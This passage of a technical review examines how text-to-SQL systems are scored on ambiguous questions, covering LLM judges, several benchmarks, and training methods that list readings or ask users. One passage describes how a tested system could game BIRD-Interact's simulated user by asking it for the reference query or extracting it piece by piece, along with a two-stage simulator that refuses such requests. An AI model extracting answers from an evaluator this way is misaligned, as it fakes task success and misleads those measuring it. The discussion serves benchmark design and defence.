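To test the judge, the researchers collected 585 queries from existing systems, 263 for Spider questions and 322 for BIRD questions. Five graduate students with experience in text-to-SQL research served as experts. Two of them judged each query independently, and the researchers kept a query only if both agreed.

Plain agreement with the experts can mislead here, because a verifier that accepted everything would agree with them 73% of the time. The researchers therefore rely mainly on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

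```
κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)
```

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the verifier and the experts each accept a query. All the model judges in the table use OpenAI's o3. The published scores don't separate the two kinds of error, but they imply the counts in the last two columns.

| Verifier | Agreement (%) | Kappa (%) | Correct queries rejected, of 426 | Wrong queries accepted, of 159 |
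|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution accuracy | 55.9 | 25.6 | 255 | 3 |
| LLM-SQL-Solver | 42.1 | 12.2 | 339 | 0 |
| FLEX | 79.0 | 56.7 | 119 | 4 |
| Prover alone | 85.5 | 60.7 | 26 | 59 |
| Prover and Refuter | 91.8 | 80.4 | 39 | 9 |

Execution accuracy almost never accepted a query that the experts thought wrong, but it rejected 60% of those they thought correct. The Prover alone accepted 37% of the wrong queries with o3 as the model and 55% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that sees only a question and a plausible query evidently accepts wrong queries too readily. Adding the Refuter, which uses the reference answer, cut the o3 figure to 6%, so the best judge in the comparison still needs a reference answer.

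These figures probably make execution accuracy look worse than it is in ordinary use. It passed only 30% of the 585 queries, but the systems that wrote the BIRD queries usually score between 51% and 72%, so the sample seems to contain unusually many queries that execution accuracy rejects. The result is good evidence that a judge can sort through rejected queries, but much weaker evidence of how often execution accuracy is wrong overall.

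Kappa also depends on the model. With the Refuter included, it was 80.4% for o3, 69.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Scores from different judges aren't comparable, so the researchers attach the model's name and release month to every score. They would replace the standard judge only with one that does better on all four of their agreement measures.

On the BIRD queries, the o3 judge disagreed with the experts 29 times, and in 26 of these it rejected a query they had accepted. About half of the 29 cases involved queries that gave the right result but could fail on other data. For example, one query counts loans to find how many accounts at a branch have running contracts, which gives the wrong number if an account has two loans. The judge's strictness is reasonable here, for the same reason that Liang and colleagues worried about the pending order. Another 11 cases were disagreements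 over units or format, such as a percentage given as a proportion between 0 and 1.

Using a judge is also slower and more expensive than comparing tables. On a single thread, ROSE took about 22 seconds and cost 0.7 US cents per BIRD question, while execution accuracy took about 1 second. At that price, a test of 500 questions would cost $3.50, but a training run that checked a million attempts would cost $7,000.

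### What re-scoring changed

The researchers then marked 19 systems again on a 500-question subset of BIRD. These are five of the results, in per cent:

| System | Execution accuracy | ROSE |
|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL-32B | 71.5 | 78.3 |
| Alpha-SQL-32B | 69.4 | 81.1 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 88.9 |
| CodeS-15B | 50.8 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4 | 49.0 | 66.5 |

GPT-5, with no extra software around it, rose from eighth place to first. CSC-SQL, which had led on execution accuracy, gained much less, and CodeS fell slightly. *ROSE* attributes these differences to training, because most of the systems trained specifically for SQL had learned from BIRD's training questions and so wrote queries the way BIRD's annotators do. If this is right, a high score on BIRD partly reflects familiarity with the annotators' habits.

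The explanation is plausible, but the size of GPT-5's gain needs checking. None of the 585 queries the experts judged came from GPT-5. OpenAI made both GPT-5 and the model that judged it, and a judge may favour queries written in a style like its own. Experts could check the gain by marking a few hundred of GPT-5's queries that execution accuracy rejected and ROSE accepted.

Ambiguity also explains only a small part of the change. In a breakdown of four systems based on the Refuter's labels, questions with wrong references accounted for roughly 45% of the disagreements between the two scores, and ambiguous questions for roughly 10%. The re-scoring results therefore support correcting reference answers more strongly than accepting second readings.

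Even the 10% is uncertain, because the labels are imperfect. When the researchers checked BIRD questions that the o3 judge had labelled ambiguous, they agreed with 12 of 16 labels. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, they agreed with 17 of 61.

### Who decides what is defensible

Someone still has to decide what counts as a second reading and what counts as a mistake. In ROSE, the researchers settle much of this in the judge's instructions. Under one instruction, "after" a year includes that year, so a query for films made after 2015 should include those from 2015, though many people would start with 2016. Under another, "How many customers placed an order?" has only one meaning, and the query must count each customer once.

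Some worked examples in the instructions are surprisingly generous. For "What is the number for flight 'BA123'?", the Refuter should accept either the aircraft's tail number or the flight number, BA123, so a system can pass by repeating the number the user typed. For a question about how many products have sold more than 10 units, the two model answers return product names and no count.

The expert data can't show where to draw the line, because the researchers dropped every query on which two experts disagreed. They acknowledge that this may leave too few borderline and ambiguous cases, which are the cases this view is about. The experts could also see the reference query and the execution-accuracy result as they judged, so their judgements were not independent of the reference. They had to write a comment only when they rejected a query, which made accepting one slightly easier.

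In one borderline case from BIRD, a question asks about the school with the highest longitude. The system chose the school farthest from the prime meridian in either direction. The experts thought this reading plausible, but the judge took "highest" to mean the largest number and marked the answer wrong. Geographers might well have agreed with the judge.

Supporters can reply that writing a single reference answer takes just as much judgement. Whoever wrote it also had to decide what "after 2015" means, and usually left no explanation. With ROSE, anyone can read the instructions, and the Prover's output has to include which reading it accepted and why. A benchmark's users can dispute a written rule or replace it with one that suits their organisation.

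Hou and colleagues want people to settle more of this before any system is tested. They ran ten systems on BIRD's development set and found that 278 of the 1,534 questions were solved by none of them. Reviewers then found wrong references for a considerable share of those questions. Hou and colleagues recommend that several annotators agree on each reference and that benchmarks mark questions with more than one valid reading. They also want someone to review queries that run but fail the automatic check. Hou and Pei both worked on ROSE, so the two papers aren't independent support for the view.

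Marking ambiguous questions explicitly would be useful even to people who prefer a single reference answer. A benchmark could accept any defensible reading only on the marked questions and report those scores separately, so that a lenient judge couldn't raise the score on clear questions. The marks would have to come from people who hadn't seen the systems' answers, or the list of accepted readings could grow to fit whatever popular models tend to write.

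### Finding out what this user meant

A more basic objection is that accepting every reading doesn't reward a system for choosing the one most users want. Suppose 90% of the people who ask for the top seller want the product with the highest revenue, and the rest want the one with the most units sold. If the verifier accepts both readings, a system that always ranks by units scores as well as one that always ranks by revenue, even though it uses the wrong measure for 90% of its users. A single reference based on what most users want would at least reward the better guess. ROSE's instructions include an extreme case, "How did the store perform this year?", where total profit and the number of different customers both pass, though a manager who wanted the profit would have no use for the customer count.

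Supporters can rightly reply that Renggli and colleagues' definition accepts only the most likely queries, so a reading that 10% of users intend would fail. They can also point out that when two readings are equally likely, a single reference only rewards guessing the same reading as the person who wrote it. A benchmark meant to test attention to a particular user can supply past queries, as *BIRD-History* does, and accept only the readings that fit them.

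The first reply works only if the benchmark's designers can distinguish a reading that is 90% likely from one that is 50% likely, and none of the judges described here estimates such probabilities. ROSE tests whether a reading is reasonable, which is a much weaker requirement, so its scores can show that a system writes competent queries for readings a person might have meant, but not that it picked the likeliest one.

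Renggli and colleagues conclude that when a system will work inside a larger, possibly automated one, developers should either restrict its input to unambiguous questions or let it clear up the ambiguity with the user. They don't suggest that returning any defensible answer is enough for a deployed system.

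## Reward systems for listing the readings

A system can also return several queries, each with a short statement of the reading behind it. For the $150 request, one query would apply the price to both kinds of business and the other only to the wellness programs. The user can pick from the first reply instead of answering a question before seeing any data. The list also shows the user that the request has more than one reading. Someone who gets only the 2-row table has no reason to suspect that another reading gives 6 rows.

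*Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) argues for listing the readings, using the example request "return the rating of each hotel". The database holds star ratings and guest scores, and the user might want either or both. A user who has never seen the database may not know it stores two kinds of rating, and would find out from the list. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) adds that other software can use the list too, such as an agent that follows up each reading separately.

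A list is almost as easy to mark as a single query, provided that the benchmark stores a reference query for every reading. The verifier runs each query in the list and compares its result with the reference results. This gives three scores:

- Recall is the share of reference results that the list covers.
- Precision is the share of queries in the list that match a reference result.
- Full coverage is the share of questions for which the list covers every reference result.

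On the $150 request, a system that returns both valid queries scores 100% on both recall and precision. If it returns only one of them, recall falls to 50%. If it returns both and a third query that applies the price only to the day spas, recall is 100% and precision is 67%. A rule that accepts any defensible answer would give full marks for one valid query, so finding the other would not raise the score.

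### Building questions with known readings

For AmbiQT, Bhaskar and colleagues kept the questions from Spider and changed the databases underneath them. They made four kinds of change, which produced just over 3,000 questions with two valid queries each:

- Columns (1,240 questions): two columns with similar names replace one. "List the ids of all students" could then refer to admission_number or roll_number.
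- Tables (1,417 questions): two tables with similar names replace one, so "How many singers do we have?" could mean counting the artist table or the performer table.
- Joins (288 questions): a second table repeats one of the columns, so a query can read everything from one table or combine the two.
- Precomputed figures (101 questions): a new table stores totals and averages, so a query can look up an average weight or calculate it.

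Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the original column names because Spider's questions often repeat them word for word, which would have made one reading the obvious choice. ChatGPT generated most of the new names.

Saparina and Lapata object that this method gives unrealistic databases, in which one table may be a renamed copy of another. For AMBROSIA, they generated new databases designed to keep both readings of a question possible:

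1. They chose 16 subject areas, such as banking and health.
2. A language model, OpenChat, proposed things and relationships that fit a pattern for each kind of ambiguity. For scope, one item had to be common to all the groups, such as a yoga class offered at every gym. Without it, a query for the activities that all gyms share would return nothing. The researchers kept 881 of the 1,883 proposals.
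3. The model wrote the SQL to create and fill the tables. The researchers rejected SQL that didn't run or didn't follow the pattern, and removed unnatural databases by hand. This left 846 databases.
4. People with SQL experience wrote each ambiguous question, along with an explicit version for each of its readings. Templates supplied the queries for scope and attachment, and annotators wrote those for vague questions. The researchers ran the queries to make sure that the readings gave different results and that none of the results was empty.

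AMBROSIA has 501 questions with scope ambiguity, 362 with attachment ambiguity and 414 that are vague. Its clear questions are the 2,965 explicit versions of these.

### The first results

Models initially did badly on both benchmarks. In 2023, Bhaskar and colleagues gave each system five attempts per AmbiQT question. ChatGPT produced both valid queries for 22.7% of the column questions and 37.3% of the table questions. RESDSQL, a leading system on Spider at the time, found at least one valid query for 68.8% of the join questions but never found both.

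Most of these systems used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial outputs at each step. The final candidates tended to be small variations on the most probable output. For example, one database stored students' names in full_name and given_name. Three of the five queries from a model called T5-3B used given_name, and the other two used "name" and "giving_name", columns that did not exist.

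Bhaskar and colleagues' method, LogicalBeam, first drafts query outlines with different numbers of joins and output columns, then fills in each outline with different table and column names. This raised full coverage to 28.0% on column questions, 42.6% on table questions and 59.4% on join questions.

In the 2024 tests on AMBROSIA, Saparina and Lapata told models to write a query for every reading. The best model, Llama 3 70B, covered 30.7% of the readings but found all of them for only 1.9% of the questions. GPT-4o found all of them for 0.4%. On attachment questions where Llama found at least one valid query, 98.2% of its valid queries applied the condition to both nouns. It answered only 24.0% of the clear attachment questions correctly, so part of its difficulty was writing the SQL itself.

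### Writing out the readings before the SQL

DisambigParse, the method from *Disambiguate First, Parse Later*, separates the search for readings from the SQL. It works in three steps:

1. Llama 3.1 8B lists the readings it can find in plain language. It usually finds only the most obvious ones.
2. A version of the same model, trained for this step, adds missing readings or states that the list is complete.
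3. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a larger model specialised in code, writes a query for each reading.

To train the model for the second step, Saparina and Lapata needed to know which readings the first step had missed. It is hard to judge automatically whether two sentences mean the same thing, so they compared query results. They wrote and ran SQL for each listed reading and counted a reference reading as missing if none of these queries returned its result.

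After training on AmbiQT questions, the method reached 53.2% full coverage on AmbiQT and 18.8% on AMBROSIA. A model trained on the same questions to write the SQL directly reached 63.2% on AmbiQT but only 0.4% on AMBROSIA. It had apparently learned AmbiQT's pattern of pairing similar names, which helps little with AMBROSIA questions such as those about gyms or day spas.

The gain on AMBROSIA came mostly from listing the readings in words, since the method scored 16.9% even without the second step. Some of the gain may also come from the stronger SQL writer, because DisambigParse used a model with 32 billion parameters, while the model that wrote queries directly had 8 billion.

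DisambigParse can add readings but never removes a wrong one. Saparina and Lapata didn't consider this a major problem, since users can ignore readings that don't apply. But they later measured a precision of 26.3% on a smaller AMBROSIA test set, so users would have had to ignore about three in four queries.

### IntentRL and its two rewards

In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata train a single model, Qwen3 4B, to find the readings and write the queries in one response. They call the method IntentRL, and it uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely:

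1. The model gets a question and a database. It reasons about what the question could mean, then writes up to five pairs, each made up of a reading and a query.
2. The verifier runs the queries and matches them with reference queries that return the same results. Each reference can match only one query, and each query only one reference.
3. The response earns a reward that depends on how many reference queries the question has.
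4. The model writes 16 responses to each question, and training favours those with higher rewards.

The two rewards are

```
R_recall    = (1/|A|) × Σ sim(p, a)     if the question has several references
R_precision = (1/|P|) × Σ sim(p, a)     if the question has one reference
```

where A is the set of reference answers, P is the set of answers the model returned, and the sum runs over the matched pairs. For SQL, sim(p, a) is 1 if the two results are the same and 0 otherwise.

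Suppose the model returns four different queries. If the question has two references and the list covers both, the reward is 2/2 = 1, and the two wrong queries do not lower it. If the question is clear and one query is right, the reward is 1/4. The recall reward therefore encourages longer lists, and the precision reward is meant to prevent them when there is only one reading.

The verifier doesn't use the written readings, so the training data only has to include the reference queries. This makes the data less work to collect, since nobody has to write explanations or clarifying questions. Human annotators later checked 92 pairs of readings and queries from 30 ambiguous AMBROSIA questions, and in 91.7% of their judgements the reading matched its query.

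AMBROSIA's training set has 1,026 ambiguous questions and 2,380 clear ones. Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous questions until they outnumbered the clear ones by three to one. When they trained on the original mix instead, full coverage fell from 74.1% to 9.2%, because the model learned to give only one answer to almost every question.

The table shows percentages on AMBROSIA's test set of 131 ambiguous and 309 clear questions. The prompted models received instructions to list every reading but no training on the task.

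| Model | Recall, ambiguous | Precision, ambiguous | Full coverage, ambiguous | Recall, clear | Precision, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 22.5 | 30.8 | 3.8 | 22.0 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3 235B, prompted | 46.2 | 48.9 | 18.3 | 74.1 | 57.8 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted, high reasoning effort | 50.3 | 45.7 | 16.0 | 82.2 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained to copy reference answers | 68.5 | 75.6 | 58.8 | 77.7 | 74.7 |
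| Qwen3 4B, IntentRL | 82.4 | 77.5 | 74.1 | 88.7 | 74.7 |

IntentRL's small model beat GPT-5.4 by 58 points, but this gap overstates the benefit of IntentRL because GPT-5.4 had no training on AMBROSIA's questions. The same small model reached 58.8% when trained only to copy AMBROSIA's reference answers. Reinforcement learning added 15 points to that, which is a fairer estimate of what the two rewards contribute.

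AmbiQT is a better test of whether the skill carries over, because IntentRL was not trained on it. IntentRL reached 49.1% full coverage there, compared with 38.2% for the prompted 235B model, 30.0% for DisambigParse and 9.1% for the model that had learned to copy answers. IntentRL had clearly learned something more general than AMBROSIA's question patterns. But its lead over the 235B model shrank from 56 points on AMBROSIA to 11, and its precision was lower, at 58.2% against 63.2%.

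Methods that use less compute to get varied answers from a model have done less well on AMBROSIA. Ten separate answers from the untrained Qwen3 4B never included every reading of any question. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) describes a method that selects three varied queries from a model's samples. In one setting, it reached 23.8% recall and 39.2% precision.

### Making a second agent disagree

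Adversarial Intent Resolution (AIR), the method Yin and colleagues demonstrate with the $150 request, needs no training. It gives separate instructions to several agents, each of which is a call to a language model:

1. The Anchor states the most likely reading and how confident it is that no other reading is reasonable. If its confidence is 0.95 or more, the search for alternatives stops.
2. The Adversary sees the Anchor's reading and has to find a different one that the wording supports. It can report that there isn't one. AIR drops any alternative to which the Adversary gives a confidence below 0.5.
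3. If the Adversary succeeds, it tries again with all the earlier readings ruled out, up to a total of five.
4. Another agent writes a query for each reading. If a query causes an error, the agent gets the error message and can try again.
5. AIR runs the queries and removes any that return the same result as another.
6. A final agent shows the remaining readings with their results and asks the user to choose.

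Ruling out the Anchor's reading addresses the weakness that Bhaskar and colleagues found in beam search. A model that has to write five candidates can make small changes to its top candidate, but the Adversary has to give a different reading from the Anchor's.

Yin and colleagues compared AIR with IntentRL in two settings. The language model received the whole database in one and only the schema in the other, as it might at a company that won't send customer records to an outside AI provider. The queries ran on the full data in both. The table gives F1, which combines recall and precision, over all 440 AMBROSIA test questions.

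| System | Full database | Schema only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to list readings | 0.610 | 0.548 |
| AIR with gpt-oss-20b | 0.718 | 0.626 |
| AIR with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.729 | 0.679 |
| IntentRL | 0.786 | 0.618 |

AIR clearly did better than prompting the same Claude model to list the readings. IntentRL did best with the full database but lost 21% of its score without the stored data, while AIR with Claude lost 7%. Yin and colleagues think IntentRL had learned shortcuts that depend on seeing the stored values, which is plausible. Retraining IntentRL on schemas alone would show whether the weakness comes from the method or only from this version of the model. On AmbiQT, where IntentRL had no training, removing the data barely affected either system.

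These F1 scores combine results on ambiguous and clear questions, and about 70% of the test questions are clear. When Yin and colleagues made AIR reject every alternative, so that it always gave one reading, it still had a recall of 0.722 and a precision of 0.862 with the full database. The normal setting raised recall to 0.818 and lowered precision to 0.707. A system can therefore do fairly well on the combined score without ever listing a second reading, which is a good reason to report results for ambiguous and clear questions separately.

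AIR is also slow. It took about 40 seconds per question with Claude, and the Adversary accounted for roughly half of that.

### Five queries, three results

Yin and colleagues found that IntentRL returned five queries for every question, clear or ambiguous, and that an average of 2.99 of them gave distinct results. AIR returned 1.76 queries on average, all with distinct results. The correct average for this test set is about 1.4, since clear questions have one reading and ambiguous ones have 2.3 on average.

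This is hard to reconcile with IntentRL's reported precision. If each reference can match only one query, five queries for a clear question score at most 20%. Saparina and Lapata report 74.7% on clear questions. Yin and colleagues report 0.758 for IntentRL over the whole test set, and they also count five queries per question. The most likely explanation is that the precision score counts repeated correct queries as separate hits. Yin and colleagues also give credit for partly correct results, which may raise their figure a little.

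If repeats count, four copies of the right query and one wrong query score 80%. A user who sees each result only once would see one right table and one wrong one, for a precision of 50%. In Yin and colleagues' counts, IntentRL gave more distinct results than there were readings on 336 of the 440 questions. At most 131 of these can be ambiguous, so at least 205 of the 309 clear questions got an extra result. With duplicates removed, precision on clear questions could therefore be no higher than 67%.

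Yin and colleagues also report a stricter score, which requires the list to contain every valid result and nothing else. With the full database, AIR met this standard on 49.1% of questions and IntentRL on 20.2%. IntentRL found every reading on 362 questions but included extra results on 273 of them. So although IntentRL is better at finding readings when it has access to the data, AIR is much better at leaving out extra results.

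An output printed in the IntentRL paper shows another problem with marking only the queries. The request is for "horror films and thriller films with a budget of 20 million", where the budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers. The model's five queries cover both readings. Two of them leave out the parentheses around the genres, and since SQL evaluates AND before OR, they apply the budget only to thrillers. But the written readings beside these two describe horror and thriller films with a budget of 20 million, almost exactly like those beside the queries that apply the budget to both genres. A user who can't read SQL therefore has no way to choose between them. Saparina and Lapata suggest comparing results to remove duplicates, but that doesn't correct the descriptions. Showing each reading's results, as AIR does, would help because the user could see that one table includes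 horror films with other budgets.

Listing more readings doesn't necessarily make answers to clear questions worse. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) tests a method that works out which choices a request leaves open before answering it. The share of ambiguous AMBROSIA questions for which the method returned every reading was 28.9 percentage points higher than with a single answer. Some gain was likely, since a single answer can rarely cover two readings. The more useful finding is that precision on clear questions changed by only −0.3 points, though the margin of 3.7 points leaves room for a small loss.

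### When the list gets too long

Two or three readings are easy to compare, but each open choice multiplies the number of readings. A question that leaves open which of two date columns to use, whether to include cancelled orders and whether to count customers or orders has eight readings, more than IntentRL or AIR can return. Saparina and Lapata accept this limit and suggest asking the user when there are more than five readings. About 7% of the general-knowledge questions in AmbigQA have more than five readings, and one has 41.

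A system could list the choices instead of their combinations and let the user settle three points separately. Scoring that would require different references, because the verifier would need both the choices a question leaves open and the valid final results.

Neither the IntentRL paper nor the AIR paper tests its output format with users. Saparina and Lapata say that nobody yet knows which format people prefer or whether the preference depends on their expertise. They think the best design is probably a list with space for the user to type something else.

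### Small and artificial databases

AMBROSIA's databases have four to six tables on average, with three to five rows in each and simple, clear names, so a whole database fits into a prompt. A company database may have hundreds of tables with abbreviated names, and a system would have to find the relevant columns before it could notice that two of them fit the question. For this reason, Saparina and Lapata treat their results on the benchmark as an upper bound.

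The clear questions in AMBROSIA may also be easy to recognise. They are explicit versions of the ambiguous questions, and Saparina and Lapata admit that some are unnaturally explicit and name parts of the database. A trained model could learn to give one answer whenever a question sounds unnatural in this way, which would work less well on short, ordinary questions with only one reading.

AmbiQT contains only ambiguous questions, so it can't show whether a system lists too many readings for a clear one. Its paired columns can also hold the same data, so the two reference queries always returned matching results on the original data in Liang and colleagues' test. On such data, comparing results can't distinguish a list that covers both columns from one that repeats the same column, and AIR would delete one of the two valid queries as a duplicate. Evaluators could reduce the problem by giving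 the two columns different values.

Both benchmarks can measure whether a system finds the readings that someone arranged the tables to produce, but not how often it would find a second reading in a real workplace, where nobody has arranged the tables that way.

### Labels for training

IntentRL uses the number of references to decide which reward applies, so its training data must show which questions are ambiguous. AMBROSIA's annotators supplied this information. An ordinary benchmark has one reference per question, so every question would be treated as unambiguous. Returning only the stored query would earn a reward of 1, but adding an equally valid alternative would reduce it to 1/2, which would train the model to omit valid second readings.

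Even in AMBROSIA, some labels are open to argument. One request is for all horror films, plus thrillers that had a budget of 20 million. AMBROSIA's label applies the budget only to the thrillers, so AIR's extra reading, which applied it to both genres, counted as an error. The label is probably right, since "all horror films" doesn't fit well with a budget limit, but the Adversary's reading isn't absurd.

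Saparina and Lapata suggest disagreement between annotators who answer the same question independently as a cheaper source of labels. BIRD's creators collected similar data by having two people write a query for each question, but the experts then settled on one. Keeping both queries wherever the annotators had understood the question differently would have produced training data for IntentRL, though someone would still have had to separate those cases from ordinary mistakes.

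### Code generation

The standard code benchmarks don't score lists of readings. HumanEval and SWE-bench have one set of tests per task. Chen and colleagues let a model make several attempts at a HumanEval problem and count it as solved if any attempt passes. But they run the same tests on every attempt, so a correct program for a second reading fails every time. Saparina and Lapata reviewed earlier work for AMBROSIA, and the research they found on vague requests for code had concentrated on asking clarifying questions. They name code as an area for future work with IntentRL.

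A code benchmark that rewards systems for listing the readings would need separate tests for each reading. The 20 task families that Liang, Gan and colleagues wrote already nearly meet this requirement, because each description fits two rules and each rule has its own expected outputs. A system could return one program for each rule, and the verifier could run both programs against both sets of tests. Larger software tasks would take much more work, since each reading of a bug report might need its own patch and tests.

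## Reward systems for asking the user

A system can also ask the user which reading they mean before it answers. For the $150 request, it could ask "Should the day spas cost $150 too?" and then write a single query. A more capable model would still need to ask, because both queries are valid and only the user knows which result they want.

Asking also makes a single hidden reference answer much fairer. Without a conversation, a system may score 0 only because it chose a different reading from the benchmark's author. If the system can question someone who knows the intended reading, a wrong result means that it didn't ask, didn't use the answer or couldn't write the query. The verifier can still compare one result with one reference.

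Some requests also have too many readings to list. *ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "high transaction amount", where the threshold could be any number. Asking also helps when several open choices would make the list too long, since three questions can settle a request with eight readings.

### Turning clear tasks into ambiguous ones

BIRD-Interact is a large text-to-SQL benchmark built around such conversations. For *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), Huo, Xu and colleagues took clear tasks from an earlier benchmark, LiveSQLBench, and had 12 trained annotators make them ambiguous. The full version has 600 tasks on 22 databases, and the Lite version has 300 tasks on 18 simpler ones. The annotators introduced three main kinds of ambiguity:

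- Vague intent: the request asks for "elderly people", and the reference query selects people over 80.
- Unstated implementation: "show average score in two decimals" becomes "show average score".
- Missing knowledge: each database comes with definitions of specialist terms, some of which depend on others. In a museum database, finding the artifacts that need "urgent care" requires a score called AVS. The annotators hid its definition, so a system that looks the term up finds a gap.

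The annotators linked each ambiguity to the fragment of the reference query that resolves it, such as `WHERE age > 80`. They also had to check that nobody could solve the task without clarification and that an expert who knew the answers could rebuild the query. Tasks in the full version have 3.9 ambiguities on average. Ten database experts reviewed a sample of 300 tasks and accepted 95.3% of the ambiguity annotations.

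Each task also has a follow-up request, which the system receives only after solving the first part. For example, a user who asked for employees hired in 2024 might then ask for only the engineers. In 190 of the 600 tasks, the system has to change the database, for instance by creating a table, and the follow-up may depend on that change.

### Two modes and their budgets

In the conversation mode, called c-Interact, the system starts with the request, the schema and the available definitions. It can ask one question per turn, up to m + p questions, where m is the number of annotated ambiguities and p, normally 3, represents the user's patience. If the first query fails, the system gets one chance to correct it.

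In the agent mode, a-Interact, the system has to look up the schema and definitions itself, and every action has a price. A question to the user costs 2 units and submitting a query costs 3. Running a trial query or reading the schema costs 1, and looking up a single column or definition costs 0.5. The total budget is

```
B = 6 + 2m + 2p
```

With four ambiguities, the system has 20 units. Four questions and one submission use 11, which leaves 9 for exploring the database or trying again.

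The main score is the share of tasks on which the system's SQL passes the tests. For requests that only read data, the verifier compares the result with the reference result. For requests that change the database, scripts written for each task check the outcome. Huo and colleagues also calculate a reward of 0.7 for the first part and 0.3 for the follow-up. In the conversation mode, these fall to 0.5 and 0.2 if the system needs its second chance.

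For requests that only read data, the standard test removes rounding and the DISTINCT keyword from both the system's query and the reference query before comparing them. A system that asks how many decimal places the user wants therefore uses a turn on an annotated ambiguity that usually can't affect its score.

The table shows success rates in per cent for four of the seven models that Huo and colleagues tested on the full version.

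| Model | Conversation, first part | Conversation, both parts | Agent, first part | Agent, both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 8.7 | 29.2 | 17.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.3 | 14.2 | 27.8 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 10.3 |
| o3-mini | 24.0 | 15.8 | 19.8 | 8.5 |

Of the seven models, GPT-5 ranked last in the conversation mode and first in the agent mode. Huo and colleagues gave it the clarification dialogues of two models that had done better in conversation, Qwen3-Coder and o3-mini, to test whether its difficulty there was in writing SQL or in asking questions. GPT-5's success rate improved with either dialogue, so it could write more of the queries once another model had asked the questions.

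Huo and colleagues also attributed more than 80% of the 50 failures they examined to ambiguities the system hadn't fully resolved. A later experiment suggests that better questions would fix only some of these failures. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, the answers to all the annotated ambiguities about intent and knowledge before it started. The model solved the first part of 171 of the 300 Lite tasks and only 225 of the 600 full tasks. The answers left out implementation choices because the marking ignores many of them, though some of the failures may have come from choices that did matter. A low score on BIRD-Interact is therefore weak evidence that a model asks poor questions, since a system can miss an ambiguity in a task whose SQL it couldn't have written anyway.

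### Keeping the simulated user from giving the answer away

Testing thousands of conversations with people would be slow and expensive, so a language model plays the user. This user simulator must be given a description of what the user wants. In BIRD-Interact, it also gets the reference query so that it can answer sensible questions the annotators didn't anticipate. A system could exploit this by asking for the query, and a simulator that only follows a prompt often reveals it.

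Huo and colleagues therefore split the simulator's work into two stages. In the first, a model sorts the system's question into one of three classes:

- AMB: the question is about an annotated ambiguity.
- LOC: the question is reasonable but the annotators didn't list it. The simulator finds the relevant fragment of the reference query.
- UNA: the question is improper, such as a request for the finished SQL. The simulator refuses to answer.

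In the second stage, the simulator writes a reply based on that class and the relevant fragment.

The researchers tested this design on 2,100 questions that people had written and labelled, with a language model judging the replies. On improper questions, a simulator using Claude Haiku 4.5 responded acceptably 32.6% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 95.4% with the two stages. With GPT-4o, the figure rose from 77.3% to 97.3%. On ordinary clarifying questions, the one-stage simulators responded acceptably about 88% to 92% of the time, and the two stages raised this to about 95%. The design blocks most direct requests for the solution, but a system can still learn the solution piece by piece through questions that the simulator allows.

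### Several ambiguities in one request

PRACTIQ, a 2025 dataset, also contains ambiguous questions and the conversations that resolve them. According to Li, Gong and colleagues, these are clear Spider questions modified to contain a single ambiguity each. One good clarifying question is enough to resolve each of them, so the dataset can't be used to test whether a system stops asking too early.

Hu and colleagues designed ARCS to have several ambiguities per question without adding them artificially. They used six unmodified databases, five from BIRD and one from Spider 2.0. GPT-4.1 generated 180 candidate questions for each database, and the researchers kept and edited the ones that were realistic and ambiguous. One example is "How many GitHub issues are opened in 2025?", which may or may not include older issues reopened that year. The researchers then wrote a query for every combination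 of interpretations. Each question took about 2.5 hours to annotate, and the finished set has 101 questions and 413 queries.

For each test, Hu and colleagues give ARCS's user simulator one randomly chosen combination of readings. They repeat this several times per question to make just over 300 tasks. A system that always commits to the same reading will therefore pass some versions of a question and fail others. This deals with the unfairness of a single reference better than BIRD-Interact does, because the test doesn't always count the annotator's preferred reading as the correct one. They also tell systems the general conventions in advance, such as whether to round numbers or include ties, so that systems don't have to ask about them.

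The systems can ask open questions, offer multiple choices or let the user set a number with a slider. Hu and colleagues favour the last two because choosing from options is easier than explaining a requirement. They measure the user's effort in reading and replying separately from accuracy. The highest execution accuracy they report is 51%, by gpt-6-sol. The best openly available model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 26.1%. It scored 52.1% when given the correct readings in advance, so it lost about half of its potential score by failing to find out what the user meant.

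### Correct answers that depend on a guess

A correct result doesn't show that a system asked everything it needed to. It may have guessed one of the readings. Li, Gong and colleagues separate these cases by checking both the final result and the questions. For a conversation τ about a request q, they define

```
Recall(τ) = |A(τ)| / |A*(q)|
```

where A*(q) is the set of annotated ambiguities and A(τ) is the set that the system asked about. They then define three outcomes:

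- Grounded success: the result is correct and the system asked about every annotated ambiguity.
- Ungrounded success: the result is correct, but the system left at least one ambiguity unasked.
- Silent failure: the result is wrong and the system left at least one ambiguity unasked.

There is also a fourth possibility, in which the system asks about everything and still gets the wrong result.

Their main tests used the 171 Lite tasks (BIRD-Lite) and 225 full tasks (BIRD-Full) that Claude Opus 4.8 had solved when given the answers in advance. They kept only the first part of each task. Using only solved tasks separates clarification from SQL skill, but it also means the results apply only to tasks where full clarification is known to be enough. They also made 297 Spider questions with several ambiguities each. Claude Opus 4.8 played both the system and the user.

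On BIRD-Lite, the model scored 22.8% when it had to answer immediately and 74.3% when it could explore the database and ask questions. This is direct evidence that interaction can help a model solve tasks it would otherwise fail. The size of the gain won't carry over to ordinary requests, because BIRD-Interact's annotators made sure the tasks needed clarification, and the filter then removed those where clarification wasn't enough. On average, the model covered only 2.6 of the 3.6 annotated ambiguities per task, even when it could ask.

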